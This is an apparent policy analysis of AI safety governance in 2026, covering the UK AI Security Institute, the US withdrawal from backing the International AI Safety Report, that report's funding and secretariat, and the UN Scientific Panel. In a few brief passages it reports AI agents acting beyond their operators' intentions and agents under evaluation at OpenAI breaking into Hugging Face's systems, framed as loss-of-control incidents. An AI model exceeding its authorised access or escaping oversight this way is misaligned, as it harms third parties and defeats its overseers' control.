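On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that companies were using AI to build their next models (De Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, and Byrne published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems. The Bletchley summit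 had discussed similar safety concerns, and the institute was raising them 21 months after it removed the word "safety" from its name.

Staffing shows a similar continuity, with some signs of the new emphasis. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) reports that the institute had more than a hundred technical experts in October 2026. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says the institute has brought top technical talent into government despite paying less than private companies. Adam Beaumont, its interim director in early 2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, became vice-chair in September and also took a post as security adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the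 AI Security Institute*, 2026).

Funding is the hardest thing to compare because ministers tend to announce packages covering several bodies. Shortly before the autumn 2026 Budget, Ingham (2026) reported in *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* that an AI package would include £120 million for the institute and £165 million for biosecurity. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives a total of £500 million for testing frontier AI, improving cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. None of these sums is an annual budget for the institute, so they cannot show whether it spends more than it did in 2024. But they make it very unlikely that the government renamed the institute in order to shrink it.

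The AI Security Institute has also moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. It was previously part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the government abolished in July 2026. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reported that AI policy was moving to the Cabinet Office. The institute describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Apart from the institute's name, the description uses neither "safety" nor "security".

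### What explains the British change

On the gravest risks, the evidence supports the government's account. The institute kept testing for dangerous capabilities, gained a team working on crime, and published work on alignment and loss of control. Its remit did narrow in one respect, which critics noticed at once. eWeek saw national security taking priority over broader social harms. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* objected instead to the partnership with the defence laboratory. The group saw the partnership as a sign that Britain was turning toward military and security uses of AI, which it considered risky in themselves.

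Kyle said social harms would still be covered because his department already had programmes for them. As he described them, those programmes support new methods and responsible adoption, and neither involves testing the leading models before release, which is the institute's speciality. The department no longer exists. According to the Institute for Government, the new prime minister moved its science, digital policy and AI functions to three different parts of government.

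Ministers still show some interest in social harms. In his October speech Narayan named several measures, including a ban on using AI to create intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and said he was working closely with Lisa Nandy, another cabinet minister, on new harms as they emerged. The criticism is therefore right about research but too broad when applied to policy. The government's most capable testing body no longer covers bias, so an international assessment that includes discrimination will probably draw less evidence from that source.

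A third explanation is that the word "security" protected the institute's funding. This is plausible, but the evidence so far does not distinguish it from the alternatives. A government that has tired of talk about AI safety will usually still pay for protection against weapons and crime, and the institute did keep its money, as one would expect if the label had worked. However, Kyle did not give this as a reason, and the large sums came in late 2026, after Burnham had taken office and AI agents had acted beyond their operators' intentions in several widely reported incidents. Those events would have been a good reason to fund the institute under any name.

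### The promise of a statutory footing

Ministers were able to rename the institute and move it between departments because no Act of Parliament defines it. Before the renaming, Labour ministers had told MPs that they would place the institute on a statutory footing and would shortly consult on binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. In a statement published by the UK Parliament, the government also promised a "highly targeted" law that would strengthen the institute's role.

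A body with a statutory footing exists by law, so a later government would have to go back to Parliament to abolish it. This status does not necessarily give the body any power over companies, and ministers told MPs that they aimed to strengthen the institute's voluntary cooperation with developers. ControlAI, a campaign group, cites the government's promise in support of its proposal to turn the institute into an independent regulator that could enforce safety standards. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends an independent technical body at arm's length from ministers, but argues firmly against making it a regulator.

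None of these proposals had become law by late 2026. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report published on 18 November by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that Britain still had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. The committee listed the lack of statutory powers to obtain models as one of ten critical gaps. It warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see new models before release, hear about incidents, or get a company to act when the two disagree about a model's safety.

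In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. A few days later, Narayan said the government would "legislate wherever necessary". For now, ministers are considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is already before Parliament. *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026) sets out plans to explore whether the bill and the rules around it could protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI systems that evade human oversight. Burnham's announcement on 30 November gave the institute a role in proposing international standards to the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, but did not include a law to secure the institute's position.

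The institute depends on goodwill for access to new models. In September 2026, the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take access for granted.

A British law might not have helped. The committee acknowledged that most of the leading models are developed by firms based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could try to make access a condition of selling in Britain, but a company might then face contradictory demands from the British and American governments. Establishing the institute in law would do more to protect it, and the staff of the International AI Safety Report who work there, from a future British government that lost interest in them.

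## The American decision not to back the 2026 International AI Safety Report

Thirty governments nominated experts for the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025. The second edition, published on 3 February 2026, listed 29 of them, all but the United States. The American government has given no public reason. It kept its seat on the Expert Advisory Panel for at least part of the year between the two editions, so the best guide to what happened is how the organisers' published descriptions of the panel changed over that time.

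### From nominee to absence

Saif M. Khan of the Department of Commerce was the American nominee for the first edition, according to the contributor list the UK government published with it. The edition appeared nine days after Trump took office, but the writers had finished on 5 December 2024, so Khan would have read the drafts while Biden was still president. Biden's administration had also joined the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), in which leaders said they intended to use assessments such as this one to guide their policies "where appropriate".

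Under Trump, the Commerce Department at first kept the American seat on the report's panel. The procedures for the first report called for a review of the panel's membership after every summit. When the UK government updated the list on 4 July 2025, five months after the Paris summit, it listed Abby Warren, the department's deputy general counsel for AI and technology, as the American member. She was listed even though Howard Lutnick, who heads the department, had removed "safety" from the name of its AI institute a month earlier. Australia and the Philippines had no nominee on the July list but were back among the nominating countries by February 2026, so a missing nominee in mid-2025 was a poor guide to which government would leave.

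Bengio's team published two shorter updates that autumn, and neither names the countries on the panel. *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) gives the membership in October as 30 countries plus the UN, the European Union and the OECD, and refers readers to a website for the names. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), published a month later, uses almost the same words. Thirty is the number with the United States included, so the country was probably still a member in November, though the team may have carried the sentence over from the first update.

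The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) names the nominating countries, including China and Britain, and the same three international bodies. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), on the chair's web page, gives the number of countries as 29. The launch announcement, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (PR Newswire, 2026), describes the report as "backed by" a panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. That was accurate, but it counts countries and organisations together, and that total fell only from 33 to 32, so a reader could easily miss that a country had left.

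Bengio confirmed the American absence to TIME magazine at the launch. Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026), a newsletter post that quotes the interview, repeats his account that the United States commented on earlier versions of the report and then declined to sign the final one. "Sign" presumably means agreeing to be named, since the published procedures include no signature. When it declined, the American government had already done much of what a panel member does.

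### Possible reasons

The Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment, so any explanation is partly guesswork, but officials seem more likely to have objected to the whole subject than to particular passages. A government that disagreed with parts of the text could have a dissent printed in the report instead of leaving altogether. The UK government was still advertising this option in July 2025, when work on the second edition was under way. The new edition had also narrowed its scope and no longer covered bias or environmental impacts, two subjects this administration particularly disliked.

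Equitable Futures attributes the refusal to a dislike of any constraints and groups it with the American withdrawals from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before. The timing fits, but the report imposes no constraints, and the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration later in February. Hostility to the United Nations may explain other American choices on AI, but it does not explain this one very well either, because the UN nominates one member of the report's panel but does not own the report. Still, nine days after the launch, the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against appointing the UN Scientific Panel, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

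The closest thing to an official explanation came months later, in a speech on another subject. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, told the Pax Silica summit in June that governments should approach AI through "the lens of opportunity" rather than "primarily through the lens of restriction". An official who thinks this way may see a report devoted to risks as an argument for restriction, even if it recommends nothing. That would also explain why the government was willing to comment on drafts in private and objected only to being named as a backer of the final report. Nobody in the administration has confirmed this explanation.

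### Why the report came out anyway

The American refusal did not delay the second edition, because no step in producing it requires a government's consent. Under the procedures that the UK government published in 2024, the panel meets at least twice while a report is being prepared, and Bengio chairs the meetings. He and the secretariat try to bring the members to agreement, and he decides if they cannot. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks Recommends Solutions* notes that the panel also helps shape the report's scope, which gives governments some influence before drafting begins.

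In his foreword to the first edition, Bengio wrote that it was important to him that the British government had agreed to the scientists' complete independence. The second edition describes the panel's contribution as "technical feedback only" and states that the writers have full discretion over the content.

Governments can comment on drafts of the report, but they cannot insist on a change or stop publication if they do not get one. Nominees of 30 governments commented on drafts of the first edition, and the writers included their feedback where they thought it was needed. The UK government's statement that neither industry nor any government influenced the content of that edition is therefore too strong if taken literally. American comments may well have changed some of the 2026 text too.

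American experts also continued to take part. Researchers from Stanford, Harvard, MIT, Princeton, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley helped write the second edition. The chair appoints the writers, so their places did not depend on the US government. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the report, so the companies that know most about the leading models could still correct what it said about those models.

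Under the IPCC's line-by-line approval, the United States could have stalled the report or bargained over its wording. But a government that has agreed to every sentence of a summary cannot easily dispute the findings afterwards. Under Bengio's rules, a government listed in the International AI Safety Report has not approved any of the text, so it gives up very little when it leaves.

### What the report lost

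All of the governments listed in the report have nominated someone, but a few have endorsed it more strongly. French and British ministers wrote a joint foreword to the first edition, and British and Indian ministers each wrote one for the second. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister, presented the report as a way to build trust and "enable adoption". His Indian counterpart, Ashwini Vaishnaw, linked AI safety to inclusion and to fair access to computing power and data. Both presented a report on risks as useful to governments whose main interest had moved elsewhere. The Trump administration could have done the same without any change to the report's text.

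The interviewer called the American move "largely symbolic", a phrase the newsletter wrongly attributes to Bengio. Bengio himself said that "the greater the consensus around the world, the better". There is a good case for the interviewer's view. The report lost no staff or writers and came out on time for the New Delhi summit. Also, because of the disclaimer about governments' views, the American name on the first edition never meant that Washington accepted the findings.

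The opposite view is that an assessment without American support can be accurate and still fail to reach the readers who could do the most with it, because the report is meant to inform policymakers. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview published at the report's launch, Bengio said that AI was advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks, and that this "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". Most of the companies he has in mind are American, and no government has more power over them than the US government.

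An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that if leaders do not prepare together for the worst outcomes of AI, they may later have to respond under intense time pressure, without the infrastructure and trust that a joint response needs. Agreeing in advance on what the evidence shows is one way to prepare that takes fairly few resources. The American absence makes this harder, although the disclaimer already limited how much the report could achieve. In a crisis, any of the 29 governments could also say that it had never accepted a particular finding.

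Losing its seat on the panel had more practical consequences for the United States than losing its name from the report. Both American nominees, whose role included promoting the findings at home, worked for the department that houses CAISI. Many other countries chose people further from government. China and Brazil nominated professors, and Japan nominated a Sony executive. An American official who had read the drafts and knew the writers could have taken a finding straight to the department's own testers, who now have to come across it themselves.

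Bengio also lost the valuable claim that the two countries with the most advanced models, which agree on little else about AI, both supported the same review of the evidence. China, the European Union and Britain still support it. Because the United States left without explanation, other governments cannot tell which findings it disputes, as a printed dissent would have shown them. A Chinese or European official reading the chapter on biological weapons, for example, cannot tell whether Washington doubts the evidence or just did not want to be named as a supporter.

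### Use in American policy since February 2026

There is little sign that American backing made officials in Washington pay more attention to the first edition than to the second, which the United States did not back. Vance did not mention the first edition in his Paris speech, even though his government's nominee was listed as a contributor.

Sayash Kapoor, one of the report's American writers, had offered the administration a reason to use it. According to Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, he thought Vance was partly objecting to the idea that making AI safer means shutting it down, and he was himself critical of arguments based on speculation about existential risk. He recommended the report to countries that want to embrace AI's opportunities, as an evidence-based overview of the risks. He also warned that companies will take bigger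 risks if governments explicitly disavow safety.

There is no clear public sign that any federal or state measure adopted since February 2026 relied on the second edition. Congress became much more interested in AI safety during the year, but for other reasons. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* described growing concern in September, after several high-profile cyber incidents, that developers could lose control of their most capable models. Senators from both parties were working on a safety bill, and people with knowledge of the talks said the main motive was an Anthropic researcher's resignation. The second edition had covered both cyberattacks and loss of control seven months earlier. Some of the senators' staff may have read it, but it did not prompt the bill.

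The Commerce Department has its own sources of evidence. Its standards agency, NIST, publishes CAISI's evaluations of models and has produced guidance based on workshops and a systematic review of the literature. CAISI has also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, evaluate AI systems before agencies buy them. With this much in-house expertise, the department can do most of its daily work without an international synthesis. But these documents do not replace the report, because other governments do not help choose the questions or review the drafts.

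State laws on the most capable models cover practices that the second edition also discusses, but this overlap is weak evidence that legislators used the report. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted such laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) summarises as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that state bills share their core priorities with international approaches and are now influencing ideas for a federal law. However, California passed its law in 2025, before the second edition existed, so that edition cannot have influenced it. The second edition itself notes that a few jurisdictions were already turning voluntary practices into legal requirements.

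More directly, some of the report's writers have studied how California should put its law into practice. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in November, was written by Ziosi and twelve co-authors, including Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the second edition, and Scott Singer, a member of its writing group. They did not need a federal nominee to bring what they knew to a state government. However, they were writing as independent experts, and California's officials are no more obliged to read their study than federal officials are to read the report.

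## How the International AI Safety Report is staffed, paid for and renewed

The United States could leave the International AI Safety Report without delaying it because Washington did not run the secretariat, pay the writers or own the text. Britain does all three, and a British minister appoints the chair, so the report would be at much greater risk if a British government lost interest.

### The staff and the text

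Britain took on the secretariat because it was hosting the first summit, at Bletchley in November 2023, where the UK government announced that it would set one up. South Korea, France and India have hosted summits since then, but the secretariat has stayed in Britain.

Bengio and colleagues list 14 people in the secretariat of the second edition, of whom nine work at AISI and five at Mila, the AI research institute in Montréal that Bengio founded. Thirteen of the 14 had already worked on the second key update in November 2025. The UK government owns the text of both publications.

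The secretariat's staff organise the work. Under the UK government's procedures of February 2024, they also advise the chair on whom to appoint as writers and how to make the report suitable for policymakers. This probably gives British officials some informal influence, though the chair does not have to take their advice. The procedures do not specify how AISI and Mila divide the work.

The British state owns the text under Crown copyright, and the report carries a series number from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry that commissioned it. But the Open Government Licence lets anyone copy and adapt the text as long as they acknowledge the source and do not claim official status, so a new host could build on the existing editions without asking Britain. It would still need its own staff, and governments would have to agree to send it their nominees.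 The team now publishes new editions and updates on the report's own website.

### What Britain could change alone

The published procedures give the chair the final say on the report but do not state who chooses the chair. DSIT's *International Resource* (2025), a procurement notice from April 2025, describes Bengio as "a direct Ministerial Appointment" for 2024/2025. The secretary of state had agreed to extend his appointment by 12 months so that he could deliver the next report. Peter Kyle, who had renamed AISI two months earlier, was secretary of state at the time.

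The person with full control over the text holds the post for about a year at a time, at the discretion of one government. There is no evidence that a minister has used this power to influence the report's conclusions. But a minister who disliked the report could decline to renew the appointment without changing the text. Members of the UN Scientific Panel have more security because they serve three-year terms.

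It is less clear who controls the rules. Pouget and colleagues wrote that Britain had established them unilaterally, while the UK government says the chair and the Expert Advisory Panel agreed to them. Both accounts could be true if British officials drafted the rules and the panel accepted them afterwards. The rules include no procedure for amending them. They apply only to the first report's two publications, and they call for a review before any further reports but do not specify who should carry it out.

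The UK government updated its page for the rules in July 2025, when the second edition was already under way. The update recorded a new list of panel members but no change to the rules. Bengio's team may have revised the rules elsewhere. If not, they had technically expired, and the second edition's independence depended on everyone continuing to follow them.

Britain could probably withdraw the AISI staff, replace the chair, stop paying Mila and rewrite the procedures without anyone's consent. Its main commitment not to do so is its promise to keep the secretariat going until the report has a long-term home. That promise is political and is not backed by a treaty or British law. Breaking it would embarrass Britain in front of 28 other governments, which would deter a country that wants influence over AI policy, but less than a law would.

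### The cost

DSIT paid for the report partly through contracts with Mila, and these are public. The UK government entered into the first, worth £200,000, on 16 August 2024. It covered the interim report and the first full edition, although the interim report had come out three months earlier.

The contract for the second edition was worth £720,000. DSIT's *International Resource* (2025), an award notice published in May with the same title as the April one, gives the contract's estimated dates as 3 June 2025 to 31 March 2026. Mila was to find, hire and pay the technical specialists who wrote the report, along with designers, proofreaders and a copyeditor. DSIT (2025) also awarded a company a £62,820 contract to translate the report.

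| Contract | Supplier | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report and first edition | Mila | £200,000 |
| Second edition | Mila | £720,000 |
| Translation of the second edition | Acolad UK | £62,820 |

The second edition thus cost Britain about £783,000 in known contracts. Before the autumn 2026 Budget, newspapers reported a £120 million package for AISI, about 150 times that amount. The full cost of the edition must be higher than £783,000, because the contracts exclude the salaries of the nine AISI staff, but there appears to be no public figure. It is unclear who pays the five staff at Mila. There is no public record of another government contributing money, although governments and companies gave their experts' time to review drafts.

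DSIT awarded the Mila contract without competition. It argued that the writers had to be accountable to Bengio as chair, and that hiring them through his institute was the only way to create a direct link. It also cited Mila's research expertise. The arrangement helps protect the writers from pressure by British officials, who do not employ them, but it ties the report to one man and his institute. Bengio's ties to Mila have since loosened. DSIT described him as Mila's director in April 2025. By February 2026, PR Newswire was listing him as a scientific advisor to Mila and as scientific director of LawZero, a non-profit organisation he founded to develop safer AI. If Britain commissions another edition, it may have to justify using Mila on other grounds or choose another contractor.

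The sums are small enough that a foundation or a middle-sized country could easily replace Britain's funding. AISI's staff would be harder to replace, because they know the other governments' nominees and work alongside the people who test new models.

### Renewal one edition at a time

The report has never had a mandate for more than its next edition. The first mandate lasted about a year, which Pouget and colleagues saw as an implicit admission that later reports might need to look different. They also worried that the work would lose momentum after the Paris summit, and advised keeping the British arrangement until a replacement was ready.

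In the press release that accompanied the first full edition of the report in January 2025, the UK government promised to keep the secretariat and said that Bengio would stay on as chair for 2025. It also said that the search for a permanent home for the report would draw on discussions at the UN, in the network of AI safety institutes and in other forums.

Work on the second edition began with a planning phase from February to July 2025, during which two special advisers assisted Bengio. After consulting widely, he narrowed the scope to risks from the most capable systems, partly to complement the UN Scientific Panel rather than duplicate it. The contract with Mila began in June, and the report came out eight months later.

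The two shorter updates in October and November 2025 were additions to the original design, since the procedures provided only for full reports and an interim version. In the International AI Safety Report's press release for the second update, Bengio said the aim was to keep giving decision-makers timely information before the next full edition. The same staff published three times in about four months. Such updates also make the report less dependent on summits, because the team can release them whenever the evidence changes.

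No third edition appears to have been announced by early December 2026. There is also no public record of a new contract with Mila since the last one ended in March, or of a further extension of Bengio's appointment. In January 2025, by contrast, the government announced its plan for the following year on the day the report came out. Work on a third edition may still have begun, since the paperwork for the first Mila contract came months after the work it paid for. The second edition took eight months from the start of its contract, so a third on the same schedule would already have to be under way to be ready for a summit in the first half of 2027.

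The next renewal became harder to predict in 2026, partly because the ministry that commissioned the report, signed its contracts and handled its correspondence no longer exists. The UK government's July 2026 fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, covers AISI's move to the Cabinet Office but does not mention the report. The practical disruption may be small, because the secretariat's British staff moved with AISI. Some of the people who know the report best have also kept or gained influence. Kanishka Narayan, who wrote a foreword to the second edition, is still the AI minister and now attends cabinet, according to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

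Second, Bengio now has another assessment to lead. As co-chair of the UN Scientific Panel, he presented its first thematic brief in September. It covered an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) describes how the brief placed the incident in the context of wider research on loss of control. The International AI Safety Report's updates were also meant to be short, timely papers on the risks of the most advanced systems. Bengio could lead both assessments, as he did in early 2026, when the report's second edition and the UN appointments came within days of each other. But a British minister looking for a reason to let the report lapse could now argue that the UN has taken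 over its job.

### Summits without a permanent staff

The report's deadlines come from the AI summit series, which has less permanent structure than the report. Summits have been six months to a year apart. Each host chose its own date, guest list and subject, and the writers had to adapt to these choices.

A month before the Paris summit, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) described the series as an improvised sequence that depended heavily on each host's ability to organise a complex event quickly. It gave the informality some credit, because governments had met regularly without a formal framework and the deadlines had pushed companies to turn promises into published plans. But it warned that later hosts might lack the first hosts' expertise in AI safety, and that the series could lose attention and focus as other forums took up AI.

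Their main proposal was to divide each summit into two tracks. One would deal with the governance of the most advanced AI, with the leading AI countries as its core members and the leading companies taking part. The other would cover AI's benefits and its wider effects on society, with more countries and an agenda set by the host. They also proposed:

- a small, semi-permanent secretariat that would serve several summits, alongside a team appointed by each host;
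- a "troika" of the previous, current and next hosts to coordinate agendas over several years;
- the choice of hosts two years in advance, through bids and a vote;
- technical and ministerial meetings between the annual summits.

Eighteen months later, governments had acted on only part of this. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a July update from the Oxford Martin School, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) noted that the summits had grown and that governments had named hosts through 2028. But the series still relied on informal governance, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat, which they thought limited its long-term effect on policy. They again argued for two tracks, a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and separate technical meetings, so that large public events would not crowd out work on the most advanced systems.

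Bengio and Benjamin Prud'homme, of the report's secretariat at Mila, co-wrote both papers, and Prud'homme's colleague Jonathan Barry joined them for the update. All three know the problem first-hand, but they also have an interest in a summit series that makes room for their report. Henry de Zoete also co-wrote the 2025 paper, which argued for more continuity between summits. His and Burnikell's letter to the prime minister shows that he has since become a director of AISI, the institute that houses the report's secretariat.

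These reforms would have helped the report in Paris, though perhaps not enough. A track on advanced AI would have given Bengio an audience of officials who had come to discuss his subject. But under the 2025 proposal, hosts would keep final authority over what their summits produce, so France could still have left the report out of its declaration. The advanced AI track would also need the United States, which has more of the leading developers than any other country and might not want to discuss their governance there. A permanent secretariat is a more modest request, and it could at least tell the report's writers well in advance when the next summit will be and who is coming.

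### Three candidates for a permanent home

Pouget and colleagues wanted an annual report on advanced AI much like the British one, with independent academics in control of the text. Unlike the British report, it would have a permanent institutional home, long-term funding and a mandate that did not need constant renewal. They judged possible hosts on competence, independence from any one government or company, robustness against political and commercial disputes, and global inclusiveness. They rated three candidates and stressed that the ratings were only a first indication.

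| Candidate | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The network of institutes was the most obvious successor, because AISI had already hosted the first report and other institutes could share the cost. Its staff would understand the newest models and have close contacts with the companies that build them. But the institutes were young, varied greatly in size and answered to their governments. The network was also smaller than the group of countries that had launched the report at Bletchley, and it was unclear whether China would ever join.

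China has still not joined the network. The network's "strong" rating for robustness rested on the assumption that a small technical group was unlikely to disagree dramatically. That has held up for shared testing methods, but it is much less convincing for a report on risks, because the American institute belongs to the same department that declined to back the second edition. Moving the report to the network would put it partly under the control of the one government that left, while China, which stayed, would have no seat in the network. The move would also do little to reduce the report's dependence on Britain, because Britain coordinates the network.

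The OECD, whose 38 members are mostly wealthy countries, seemed the more reliable choice to Pouget and colleagues. It has long produced annual technical reports, such as its *Economic Outlook*, and it already had experience with AI. Its weaknesses were its reputation as a club of rich nations and its need for consensus among members. China, like India and Brazil, could take part as a "key partner" but not as an equal.

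The OECD has become more closely connected to the report since 2024, and Bengio's team used new OECD research to develop the second edition's scenarios for AI's future. But the United States is a member, so the OECD's consensus rule is a more serious problem than it seemed in 2024. The United States could not stop Britain from publishing the second edition, but it might be able to block an OECD decision to host or fund the report, even if independent scientists controlled the text.

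The International Science Council is a non-governmental organisation that coordinates national and international scientific bodies. It scored highest on independence and inclusiveness because it could bypass intergovernmental politics, and it already works closely with the UN. Pouget and colleagues had doubts about its funding, which often comes project by project, and thought it might have less leverage with AI companies than a body with deeper ties to governments.

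The council has given no public sign of seeking the role, but the American departure has strengthened its case. No government could block the council's report by withholding consent, and its funding problem looks manageable given contracts of less than £1 million. Access to companies is the more serious obstacle. The leading developers reviewed the second edition for a secretariat inside an institute that also tests their models, and they might give less time to a scientific council that does no testing. Britain could reduce this problem by lending staff and continuing to pay, although the report would still depend on British goodwill.

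Britain and the other countries have not announced an agreement on any of the three, so the temporary arrangement has lasted through two full editions, largely because it works and nobody has had to replace it. The UN is the remaining option, but Pouget and colleagues did not recommend it as a host for this report. They thought it would have to spread its resources over too many subjects, and that running a scientific report alongside a more political one could compromise the scientists' independence. They preferred that the UN produce a slower, broader assessment with governments closely involved, and that the two bodies sign an agreement under which the UN would formally request the independent report each year. But they added that if the world could sustain only one process, a scientific report led by the UN would probably be the most viable.

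## The UN panel: a General Assembly mandate and American opposition

The International AI Safety Report relies on Britain for its staff, funding and the appointment of its chair. No government has that much control over the UN Scientific Panel. Its mandate comes from the General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote and none has a veto. The United States let the Assembly create the panel in August 2025, rejected UN governance of AI a month later, and forced a vote on the panel's members in February 2026. The United States lost that vote 117 to 2, and the panel published its first report less than five months later. The United States can still harm the panel, mainly through the UN's budget and the coming decision on whether to renew the panel's terms.

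### Resolution 79/325

In September 2024, before Trump returned to office, a UN advisory body recommended a scientific panel on AI, similar to the international bodies that assess climate change and atomic radiation. That month, member states promised to create one in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology. Spain and Costa Rica then led months of negotiations over the details, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. Many Western governments wanted an independent body of experts chosen on merit, while many developing countries stressed sovereignty and wanted states to shape the panel. The resolution accommodates both views by having the Secretary-General recommend 40 experts and the Assembly appoint them.

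The experts serve for three years in a personal capacity, and their main job is to write one report a year. Most of the other rules that the UN General Assembly adopted concern the panel's independence and balance:

- No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve.
- Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep these disclosures up to date.
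- The members choose two co-chairs, one of whom must come from a developing country and the other from a developed one. They may also choose up to three vice-chairs.
- The annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel may add thematic briefs when it thinks they are necessary.
- The co-chairs may brief the General Assembly up to twice a year, in addition to presenting the annual report at the Global Dialogue.

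UN records show that the General Assembly's president submitted the draft resolution. Some commentary wrongly describes it as an American initiative. Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN Reaches AI Consensus*, for example, says that the United States sponsored it and 123 countries co-sponsored it. The mistake probably comes from an earlier resolution, of March 2024, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. The United States led that resolution and more than 120 other countries backed it, as Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024) reported.

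The error matters because it makes the United States look like a sponsor that later voted to abandon its own project. The United States had only stayed silent when the UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), from Spain's Foreign Ministry, took this as a sign of broad support, but adoption without a vote shows only that no state asked for one.

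American diplomats showed at the same meeting that they were willing to vote alone. They called for a vote on a text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it. The United Nations' official summary, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, covers speeches on the AI panel for the developing countries and the European Union, but none by the United States. It is unclear why the Americans let the panel through, since the AI Action Plan had criticised international governance bodies a month earlier. By doing so they gave up their best chance to stop it, because ending the panel once it existed would take a majority they did not have.

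### The American objections

Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, presented the American position at a UN Security Council debate on AI on 24 September 2025. He said the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI (United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). He argued that broad over-regulation encourages centralisation, stifles innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He trusted instead in free citizens, cooperation between statesmen and the independence of nations. Bengio had told the Council earlier in the debate that humanity could lose control of advanced AI, but Kratsios listed "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations that he thought endangered progress. He did not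 mention the new scientific panel.

The UN launched the Global Dialogue the next day. The United States stayed away, although Microsoft and Meta took part. In October the United States repeated its position to the General Assembly's disarmament committee. Its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) calls efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive" and says AI governance must respect national sovereignty.

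The General Assembly considered the Secretary-General's list of 40 experts on 12 February 2026. The Assembly often approves appointments without a vote, as it did that afternoon when it appointed an American, Paul Hanna, to a UN oversight body. But the United States asked for a recorded vote on the AI panel. UNRIC reports that the US representative objected to the panel "as currently constituted" and called both the panel and the Dialogue a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence. She urged the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and to leave alone the technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition in this century.

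The speaker was Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the American mission. Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes her as saying, "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate." She said the United States would not hand authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, because those regimes wanted to impose their vision of controlled, surveilled societies. It would work with like-minded countries instead. She also complained that the UN had chosen the panel's members in a "non-transparent way".

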